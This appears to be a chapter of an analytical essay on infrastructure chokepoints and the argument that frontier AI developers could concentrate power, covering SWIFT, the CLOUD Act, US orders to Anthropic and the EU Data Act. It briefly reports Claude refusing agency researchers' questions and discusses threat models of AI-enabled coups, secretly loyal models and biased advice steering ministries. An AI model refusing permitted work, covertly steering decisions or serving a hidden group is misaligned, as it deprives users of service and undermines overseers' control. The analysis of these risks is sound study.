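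The chokepoint effect followed in 2012, when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions had been using SWIFT. In January an American pressure group accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme, and in February a Senate committee approved a provision that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT. In March the EU banned financial messaging services from serving Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT's chief executive called the disconnection "extraordinary and unprecedented" and said the EU's decision had forced it.

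Farrell and Newman report that the ban hurt Iran's banks and that Iran made lifting it a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. The ban's own effect is hard to isolate because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and the remark Farrell and Newman quote from Iran's foreign minister is about sanctions in general.

In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and demanded that SWIFT cut off Iranian banks again, this time against the EU's wishes. SWIFT complied, but said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. It had reason to word this carefully, because EU law by then forbade European companies to obey the American sanctions on Iran. Faced with contradictory orders, SWIFT obeyed the side that could do it more harm. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate channel for trade with Iran in 2019, but it completed only one transaction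 before they closed it in 2023.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

SWIFT could move European data out of the Treasury's reach by storing them in Switzerland, but an American company cannot do this so easily. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails that it stored in Dublin, arguing that a US warrant did not apply in Ireland. An appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). A provider under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores them. A European company with enough business in the United States may fall under the same rule.

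So if the pensions ministry rented servers in its own capital from an American provider, their location would not protect its records. But American investigators would still need a warrant or another legal order to obtain them. To read someone's emails, investigators generally have to show a judge probable cause to believe that a particular account contains evidence of a crime. The Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store, so a ministry that keeps its own encryption keys can ensure that the provider has only unreadable text to hand over. The Act also gives no one the power to suspend a service.

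A provider can challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law. The Act sets out a procedure for this only where the foreign government has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Elsewhere the provider has to rely on general principles of respect between legal systems. The customer may have no chance to object, because a court can forbid the provider from disclosing the order.

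The CLOUD Act mostly concerns criminal investigations, though European debates often treat it as the main route by which the American government could read foreign data. Intelligence agencies have had other powers, including one under a 2008 amendment to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that allowed them to obtain foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened.

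### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and its former defence minister. The first person listed was Karim Khan, the court's British chief prosecutor. American sanctions make it a crime for American companies to provide services to a listed person without a licence.

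The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

Both statements could be true, since the court may have kept its service while one man lost his account. Microsoft's statement did not make clear whether Microsoft disabled the account or the court's own technicians did so to protect everyone else's. Either way, the American sanctions are the obvious reason. They applied only to named people. If the United States had sanctioned the court as a whole, Microsoft would have needed permission to keep serving it.

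In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office programs with OpenDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German government. The switch was manageable because the court has only about 1,800 workstations. It makes the court less exposed to American orders and somewhat more reliant on Germany, which has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

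Sanctions on individuals affect their private lives as well as their work. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, in August 2025. He told Le Monde that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, though he lives in Europe and nobody has accused him of a crime. Banks and shops outside the United States sometimes stop serving sanctioned people too, out of the same caution that led game stores to remove lawful titles.

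### An order to exclude foreigners

Sanctions name the people a company may not serve. In June 2026 the American government went further and told Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, to exclude everyone who was not an American. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. In a post quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic said the government had cited "national security authorities" and told it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according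 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The directive rested on export control law, which originally dealt mainly with goods leaving the country. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would explain how the law could apply to a foreign engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

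Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with cybersecurity tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The government may have had good reasons to keep details of a security flaw out of a letter, but without those details neither Anthropic nor its customers could judge whether the government's response was proportionate.

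CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for all customers within hours, while older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press release, says that the company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. An online service may have a customer's email address and card number but no proof of nationality. Americans therefore lost access under an order aimed at foreigners.

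Farrell and Newman wrote that the United States lacked the institutions to use its technology companies as chokepoints. Seven years later, the Commerce Department found a usable power in a law meant for other purposes. Domestic institutions may therefore protect foreign users less than the theory suggests, because officials can reinterpret an existing law much faster than a legislature can pass a new one.

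Anthropic complied but publicly argued for different rules. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Like any firm that proposes rules for its own industry, Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but such a process would also give customers published reasons that they could contest.

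### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Less than four months earlier, Anthropic had refused a government demand. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for military customers banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without human control.

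In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Using the Act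 would have treated Anthropic as indispensable to the armed forces, even though the label would have marked it as a danger to them.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and several announced within hours that they were doing so. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months while the department moved to another supplier, so evidently the department found it hard to switch too.

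### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

A four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. If so, Anthropic would have had the same kind of power as SpaceX had over Ukraine's army. The evidence in the California case pointed the other way, and the government did not rebut it:

- Once the department or a contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see what users ask it.
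- The model does not change on its own. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before they approve it.
- Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms of use. The two bans were only promises in a contract.

Within weeks the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update. Anthropic could still refuse a new contract or withhold its next model. That leverage grows if models improve quickly, because a customer that stays with an old one falls behind, but it is far weaker than the power to turn off a system in use. Starlink and Claude were both critical to the armies that used them, but SpaceX could cut off service because it ran its own satellites, whereas Anthropic handed over a finished product.

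### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Decision** | 27 August 2026, by one judge | 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
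| **Must the supplier be hostile?** | Yes | No, it is enough that its product poses a risk |
| **Did the government violate the Constitution?** | Yes, it punished Anthropic for its speech and gave it no hearing first | No |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Agencies were also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. She stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked but could not order a boycott of one it had stopped using.

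The Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms.

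Lin had described what appear to be the same two episodes differently. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection before the government took any measures against Anthropic. The Washington court's concern is still understandable, since a commander who hears that a supplier has doubts may wonder what the next version will refuse to do. But there was little evidence that this had endangered any operation.

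Anthropic's defeat in court matters more to its customers than its victory, because contractors who rely on Claude for federal work remain exposed to legal risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found the reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports. Two days later, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed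 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

The government has a serious argument that elected officials should decide how an army fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the laws of war and surveillance, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. No general would want to depend on that call. But a supplier that refuses a condition doesn't take the decision away from the government as long as it can buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department at about the time of the break. If every leading developer had insisted on the same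 two bans, the companies would together have been setting military policy.

### Whose power is it?

The objection is right that a determined state prevails over a firm within its reach. SWIFT kept its records from investigators through the 1990s but handed them over once the Treasury issued subpoenas. Anthropic disabled its best models within hours of receiving a government letter. Each firm had discretion only until a government with jurisdiction over it gave an order.

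Even so, firms sometimes resist government orders, so they are more than instruments of the state. Microsoft contested a single warrant for more than four years. SWIFT moved its European data to Switzerland, and the Treasury then had to negotiate for data it had previously taken. Anthropic refused a direct demand from the defense secretary and won in one of two courts. It could afford to refuse because it had many other customers, although it estimated that the measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A small supplier that depended on military contracts would probably have agreed to the demand.

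Firms also make decisions when they carry out orders. Officials told Anthropic whom to exclude, and the company complied in a way that cut off Americans as well. A bank unsure of the scope of a sanctions order may close more accounts than the law requires. The person who loses an account cannot easily tell whether the government's order or the company's caution was responsible.

State command solves the problem of visible authority only for some orders and some people, even though the official who gives the order holds a public office. The Treasury's access to SWIFT was secret for almost five years, and the telegraph companies' cooperation in Project SHAMROCK was secret for three decades. When an order is public, citizens can at least vote against the government that gave it and challenge the order in court. But Khan and Guillou cannot vote in American elections, and neither can most of the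 foreigners whom the Commerce Department wanted to exclude from Fable 5.

Foreign firms and governments also have weaker legal rights. Lin noted that the military procurement statute omits the usual hearing for a supplier, presumably because Congress expected hostile suppliers to be foreign and so to have no right to due process. Anthropic could invoke the First and Fifth Amendments because it is an American company. A foreign firm in the same position might have had no such claim, and a foreign ministry that rents its computers from an American provider would depend on that provider to go to court for it.

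## The concentration-of-power argument about AI companies

Some researchers and campaigners argue that the few companies that build the best AI models could gain far more political power than earlier infrastructure operators had, because a model can write a message or recommend a payment. Telegraph companies delivered messages that other people had written, and SWIFT passes on instructions from banks that have already decided to pay.

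At the pensions ministry, the difference would appear in how disputed claims are decided. The ministry gets 100,000 of them a year, many from people whose former employers kept poor records. Officials used to read each file and decide. Now a model reads the file and drafts a decision with reasons, and an official signs it. She can refuse to sign, but she knows the case mostly from the model's summary and has ten more to finish that day.

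A cloud provider can stop the ministry's payments but cannot choose who receives them. A firm whose model drafts the decisions might be able to. The argument has five premises:

1. Few firms can build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.
2. Governments and companies give these models work that requires judgement, such as assessing a claim or drafting a law.
3. They then find it hard to take the work back.
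4. Whoever controls the models can steer the results.
5. Regulators, courts, journalists and voters would not notice the steering, or could not stop it.

### Who would end up with the power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence that nobody plans. It argues that governments look after people partly because they need them. Besides voting, citizens pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other states might also become less responsive. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is.

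*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate seizures of power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. A small group that could replace them with AI systems would not have to persuade them. Someone might also train a model to secretly serve one person or group.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes several ways power could become concentrated, each of which would make the others easier. A small group might seize an institution, become rich enough to ignore it, or weaken other people's ability to understand what is happening. In an invented scenario, a company called Apex AI supplies the advisory systems for an American government council. The president wants to block a merger Apex has planned, but the council's economic models predict collapse if he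 does, and his proposal "dies quietly".

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the largest of them can profit from their market position with the AI that already exists. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the data centres that AI developers rent, and the largest technology companies also own the software through which most customers will encounter AI.

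| Version | Who gains power | How | Is it deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kulveit and colleagues** | Perhaps no person at all | Institutions stop needing people | No |
| **Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar** | A small group in a company or government | AI systems replace the people whose help a coup needs | Yes |
| **80,000 Hours** | A very small number of people | Seizures of power, wealth and distorted information | Partly |
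| **AI Now Institute** | The largest technology companies | Control of data centres and of access to customers | Yes, as ordinary business strategy |

The versions of this argument can't all support one another. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, company executives may also lose their influence, because a firm that insists on human decisions would fall behind competitors that don't. Their account gives reasons to expect institutions to hand over judgement to AI and fail to get it back, but much less reason to think that a developer would then be in charge.

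### Counting the firms

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market with four equal firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal firms that would produce that score. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which is equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

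Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the index to compare the layers of the AI supply chain.

| Layer | HHI | Equal suppliers with the same score | Largest supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | 8.7 | One developer, 19% |
| Cloud | 1,410 | 7.1 | Amazon |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip | 4,174 | 2.4 | One firm, about 57% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC of Taiwan, 90% |
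| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 9,804 | 1.0 | China, 99% |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | About 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML of the Netherlands, 100% |

Concentration rises steeply towards the physical inputs, partly because Akimitsu's score for gallium treats all of China as one supplier instead of counting firms. Counting by country also makes models look much more concentrated. Frontier models released in 2025 score only about 490 by developer, while those released in the first seven months of 2026, of which there were only 23, score about 5,500 by country. The country score is high because American and Chinese organisations build nearly all frontier models. The scores for memory, packaging and chip-printing machines do refer to firms, so the finding holds for chips.

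Control of a critical supply gives only limited support to the argument about AI companies, because it is a power to stop something and the argument depends on a power to steer. ASML could slow down every AI developer in the world by withholding its machines, but it has no say in what a model drafts for a pensions ministry. Akimitsu points out that such suppliers hardly threaten their customers through prices either. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would add less than 1%, but without gallium the manufacturer could not make the chip at all. Governments hold much of this power. China, for example, banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

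That power would lie with the developers. The low score for frontier models suggests that they have plenty of competition, but it is based on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many different models. Its users are already set up to switch between models, and Akimitsu treats the figure as a rough proxy for a census. Ordinary people mostly use an app from one company. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users.

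Frequent changes of leader are better evidence that no developer has a secure lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted 17 such changes on its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. In May 2026 it also estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the pensions ministry can make do with a model that far behind, no single developer can force concessions from it by threatening to withdraw access.

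But the lead could have changed hands 17 times among the same three or four companies, so the count is weak evidence of whether a newcomer could join them. An open model also needs chips to run on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a customer may be able to choose among several models that all depend on the same cloud provider.

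The AI Now Institute argues that cheaper models do not threaten the cloud companies, because they can charge for computing capacity if it stays scarce, and people will use models more if the models become more efficient. Nvidia, the chipmaker, saw its share price fall nearly 17% in one day in January 2025 because of DeepSeek, an inexpensive Chinese model, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose that day.

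The argument is hard to test because it holds that scarcity and abundance both favour the same firms. It would fail if customers decided that AI was not worth paying for, and the institute itself calls the industry speculative. The institute's point about ownership still matters, because a ministry that switches AI developers may well remain dependent on the same infrastructure owner. That owner can cut off the ministry's service but does not normally write its decisions.

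### Handing over judgement

Governments use frontier models, sometimes for sensitive work, as the American armed forces' use of Claude shows. It is harder to say how much judgement they have handed over to these models. User numbers do not measure this, because they include people who ask a chatbot for a recipe, which delegates nothing important.

A model can find the relevant documents in a file, draft a decision for an official, or make the decision itself. When it drafts a decision, who really decides depends on what the official does with the draft. A pensions ministry, for example, could count how often its staff change the drafts. If they change one in five, they are probably still using their own judgement. If they change one in five hundred, either the model is very good or the staff have stopped reading the drafts. To find out which, the ministry could slip in some drafts with deliberate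 mistakes and see how many its staff catch.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, not from measurements of this kind. They say that a company that checks every decision by hand will be slower and more expensive than a competitor that trusts its AI systems, and that armies will feel the same pressure from foreign armies. They also expect rulers to like AI administrators, who never take bribes or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

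The argument is more convincing for a hedge fund than for a pensions ministry, which has no competitors. The ministry would mainly save money, and parliament could decide that human review is worth the cost. But parliament would have to renew that decision in every budget, while savings tend to last once they are made.

### Two ways back

If the ministry became unhappy with its AI supplier, it could switch to another one or give the work back to people. One of these options would be much harder than the other.

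Changing models involves the usual switching costs, and because no contract fully describes how a model behaves, a replacement may be just as good and still treat some claims differently. The problem grows with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and use other software along the way. If checking a claim takes ten steps, and a new model handles each step as the old one did 99% of the time, about one claim in ten will be handled differently in at least one step (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). At 100,000 claims a year, somebody has to review about 10,000 cases and decide which model was right.

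Marciniak argues that concentration raises switching costs, but provides no measurement of them. The nearest thing to a measurement is the Defense Department's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months while it moved to other suppliers. The department had plenty of money and alternatives, but also unusually strict security rules. British cloud customers almost never change provider, though a model may be easier to replace than a database. OpenRouter's customers can send a simple request to a different developer at any time, but an agent connected to twenty government systems may be harder to move.

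Going back to people could take much longer. Without AI, one official can settle 250 disputed claims a year, so the ministry needs 400 officials. With a model to draft decisions, each official can settle 2,500, so the ministry needs only 40. If it lost all its models, those 40 would settle 10,000 claims in the first year and leave 90,000 people waiting. If the ministry added 120 officials a year, it would be back to full strength after three years, provided enough experienced people remained to train them.

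Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill because they expect machines to take it over, and employers stop paying for the training. The skill can therefore become scarce before machines are good enough to replace it.

A ministry that can switch AI models but can't go back to having people do the work depends on the AI industry, but not on any one company. As long as several developers compete for its business, a threat from one of them would have little effect. The ministry would still be vulnerable if all its possible suppliers wanted the same concession, or if one government could give orders to all of them.

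### Steering the results

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time. If the customer has installed its own copy, as the Defense Department had, the developer can change that copy only when the customer accepts a new version.

Even a small change to the model could affect many people. Suppose the pensions ministry normally refuses 30% of disputed claims, and a new version of the model raises this to 32%. An official who signs 200 decisions a month would see about 64 refusals instead of 60. Her monthly figure typically varies by six or seven through chance alone, so she would have no reason to be suspicious. Over a year, the ministry would refuse 2,000 more people, while chance typically changes the annual total by only about 145. A statistician looking at that total would see that something had changed, but would still have to rule out a new law or a weaker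 set of claims.

So people can detect steering when a model makes many similar decisions and somebody keeps count. But an AI company is unlikely to care who gets a pension. It might care a great deal about a briefing on whether to tax cloud services or move the ministry's records to a competitor. The minister asks for such a briefing only once, so there are no similar briefings to compare it with.

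80,000 Hours worries about biased advice of this kind, which could be deliberate or could come from training that nobody examined carefully enough. An accidental bias might benefit the company without giving it power in the sense of getting its way over resistance. It would give the company that kind of power if someone there noticed the bias and chose to leave it alone.

The minister has some protection, because she can ask human advisers and put the same question to models from two developers. Comparing the models' answers would be a good check when she is deciding whether to buy from one of those developers, but a poor one when she is deciding whether to tax both, since both would have the same interest in her decision.

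The Apex AI story shows how a company could use biased advice, but it is fiction. It assumes that one company supplies most of the advice and that less advanced systems cannot detect what that company is doing. Both assumptions look less likely for now because the leading AI developer has changed often since 2024. Both would become more plausible if one developer automated its own research and pulled far ahead, which is why 80,000 Hours gives that possibility so much attention. 80,000 Hours acknowledges, however, that such a surge might never come or might soon end.

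### What outside evaluators can see

An outsider would have to examine the model to find a bias in its advice, and would normally need the company's permission to do so. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

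The form of access limits what an evaluator can find. With black-box access, she can only ask the model questions and read its answers. She could submit 10,000 invented pension claims and look for unfair refusals, but she would probably miss a bias that appeared only in advice about cloud contracts, unless she thought to ask about them. Access to the model's internal workings would give her other ways to look for problems. She would also want to know that she was testing the version the ministry uses.

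Adan and colleagues set three conditions for independent evaluation: evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings, able to run and repeat the tests, and able to continue when the next model comes out. An evaluator who relies on free computing credits from a developer may meet the first condition but fail the third, because the developer can stop the credits. That risk might lead her to go easy on the company without anybody asking her to.

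Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In one joint exercise in 2025, Kenyan researchers designed tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. The Kenyan researchers are listed as co-authors of the report, but it is unclear whether they could have repeated the tests themselves. None of the African projects that designed their own tests but relied on others' computers, money or model access achieved more than partial independence.

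The study relies on public documents, and many of the obstacles it found were shortages of money or computers. It does not show how often developers turn evaluators away or object to their results. But evaluators still depend on developers, much as American regulators had to judge Western Electric's prices from the company's own records. Unless a law on AI audits gives evaluators a right to examine a model, the developer can choose who examines it.

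### Whether anyone could stop it

Governments have had some power over AI companies once they knew what they wanted, as the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 showed. But in that case the American government was dealing with an American company, and the pensions ministry of a smaller country might find it much harder to get what it wanted.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out opposition altogether. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, he says, every reaction makes the problem worse. Economic power brings political influence, which brings more economic power. But people also react in ways that slow a process down, such as organising, striking, voting for different parties or refusing to use a product.

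They may do this before the technology has done much harm. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers who believe it withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of what AI will do could cause political conflict well before AI can do those things. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity". At the pensions ministry, one newspaper story about a widow whose claim the model rejected might be enough to return decisions to officials, even if the model made fewer mistakes than they had.

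Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because the pressures reinforce one another, and because those who hold out will lose to those who don't. 80,000 Hours adds that people may rely on AI systems for the information they would need to organise. Jedlička's historical comparisons show that opposition is likely, but not that it succeeds. His list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which would work against the opposition. Neither side has measured how strong these forces are.

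### Concentration is not yet catastrophe

Many markets have only a few suppliers, and most of them have never threatened democracy. Marciniak says that concentration does not by itself violate anyone's rights, and that large firms can offer reliable services and make good tools widely available. He sees the greatest danger where four conditions coincide: people need the service, they cannot easily replace the provider, they cannot see how it makes decisions, and nobody can review those decisions. A company with a small market share could meet all four conditions for one ministry, while a very large one might meet none.

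A concentrated market falls well short of a catastrophe. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration of power by three steps: AI must enable an actor to gain power, the actor must use that power to disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can reverse it. Market shares are relevant only to the first step.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about delegation. People who hand decisions to AI systems may still be able to overrule them, replace them, and change the arrangement through institutions. Anyone arguing that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how people would lose each of these abilities, and evidence that they would lose one is not evidence that they would lose the others.

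If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8⁵). At 50% each, it is about 3%. These numbers are illustrative and cover only this route to concentrated power. A coup with military AI systems, for example, would not require a pensions ministry to have lost the ability to assess claims.

The objection is strong against predictions of catastrophe but weaker against the claim that an AI company could gain some influence over a government without disempowering most of the population or making its position permanent. The company would need only one ministry that relied on its model for advice, could not quickly replace it and did not check that advice. Governments can get into that position even with ordinary software, as the British Post Office did with Horizon.

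### A few developers or many

One can also argue that concentration makes AI safer. A regulator with 60 inspectors can assign 12 to each of 5 developers, but only one to each of 60. In a concentrated industry, inspectors also have fewer sites to watch. Akimitsu cites earlier research observing that computing capacity is unusually easy to govern, because officials can detect it, count it and withhold it, and because so few companies make the equipment.

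80,000 Hours mentions other possible benefits. A single developer would have no competitor to race against, and so less reason to cut corners on safety. If only one organisation had the most dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use them to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours takes these points seriously but doubts that they are decisive, because developers might take greater risks while trying to become the only one, and governments have other ways to deal with the dangers.

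A single large company can be hard to supervise. AT&T's regulators, for example, had no comparable supplier against which to check its prices. An inspector overseeing a single AI developer would likewise have to rely on the company's own account of which safety tests are possible. If there were five developers, she could ask why one says a test is impossible when the other four run it every month. But with very many developers, she could not inspect them all, and the most careless one might cause harm.

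The number of AI developers also affects who might abuse government supervision. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government control over AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power but also make it easier for officials to do so. If one agency had authority over a single developer, people seeking power would be tempted to take control of that agency. A handful of developers under more than one supervisor looks like a reasonable compromise, though nobody knows the best number, and the market may not produce a handful.

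### Observed, extrapolated or conjectured

The premises of the argument differ widely in how much evidence supports them.

| Premise | Standing in late 2026 | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms can build frontier models | Observed for chips and computing capacity. Few firms lead in models too, but none has a secure lead | One developer stays ahead for a year or more, or open models fall much further behind |
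| Governments and companies hand over judgement | Use for drafting and analysis is observed. A general loss of human judgement is extrapolated | Officials fail to catch deliberate mistakes in AI drafts |
| They find it hard to take the work back | Extrapolated, mainly from cloud services and one military customer | Agencies need years to change supplier, or cannot work without AI at all |
| Whoever controls the models can steer outcomes | Developers' ability to change models on their own servers is observed. Its use to move a government is conjecture | A documented case in which biased advice changed an official decision in the developer's favour |
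| Existing checks would not notice or could not act | Evaluators' dependence on developers is observed. The failure of every other check is conjecture | A serious bias stays hidden for years, or a government finds one and cannot correct it |

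## What has been tried to limit operators' power

Governments can limit the power that operators already have without first settling how powerful AI companies might become. They can make it easier for customers to switch operators, forbid operators to turn customers away, shield them from foreign orders or inspect them. Each approach weakens a different mechanism of power, so a right to change provider does little for a pensions ministry whose provider reads its files. The measures also differ in legal force, from statutes with penalties to promises that a company can withdraw.

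### Making it cheaper to leave

The European Union's Data Act is aimed at switching costs. It has applied to cloud services since September 2025, and its text on EUR-Lex sets these terms for a customer who wants to move:

- The provider can require at most two months' notice.
- It then has 30 days to help with the move and must keep the service running meanwhile. If 30 days is technically impossible, it has to explain why and can take up to seven months.
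- The customer can extend this period once, for as long as it thinks it needs.
- Until 12 January 2027 the provider can charge no more than its direct costs for the switch. After that it can charge nothing.

The pensions ministry would have saved €8.7 million by switching to a cheaper provider, but the move would have cost €10 million. If transfer charges made up €200,000 of that, banning them would cut the cost to €9.8 million, still more than the ministry would save, so it would stay. Most of the cost comes from rewriting software and retraining staff, which the Act hardly affects.

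The right to extend the move is more useful to the ministry. If it needs eighteen months, it can insist that service continue for that long, so the provider could not legally carry out a threat to stop tomorrow. But this protection applies only after the ministry has decided to leave, so it doesn't help a ministry that wants to stay but fears a suspension.

A provider's technical duties when a customer switches providers depend on the service. A firm that rents out only basic computing must take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results from the new provider. Sellers of more elaborate services need only offer open interfaces and, where no common standard exists, export the data in a machine-readable format. Neither kind of firm has to hand over its own technology. Services built mainly for one customer, which may well include a system that calculates a country's pensions,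 are exempt from the ban on switching charges.

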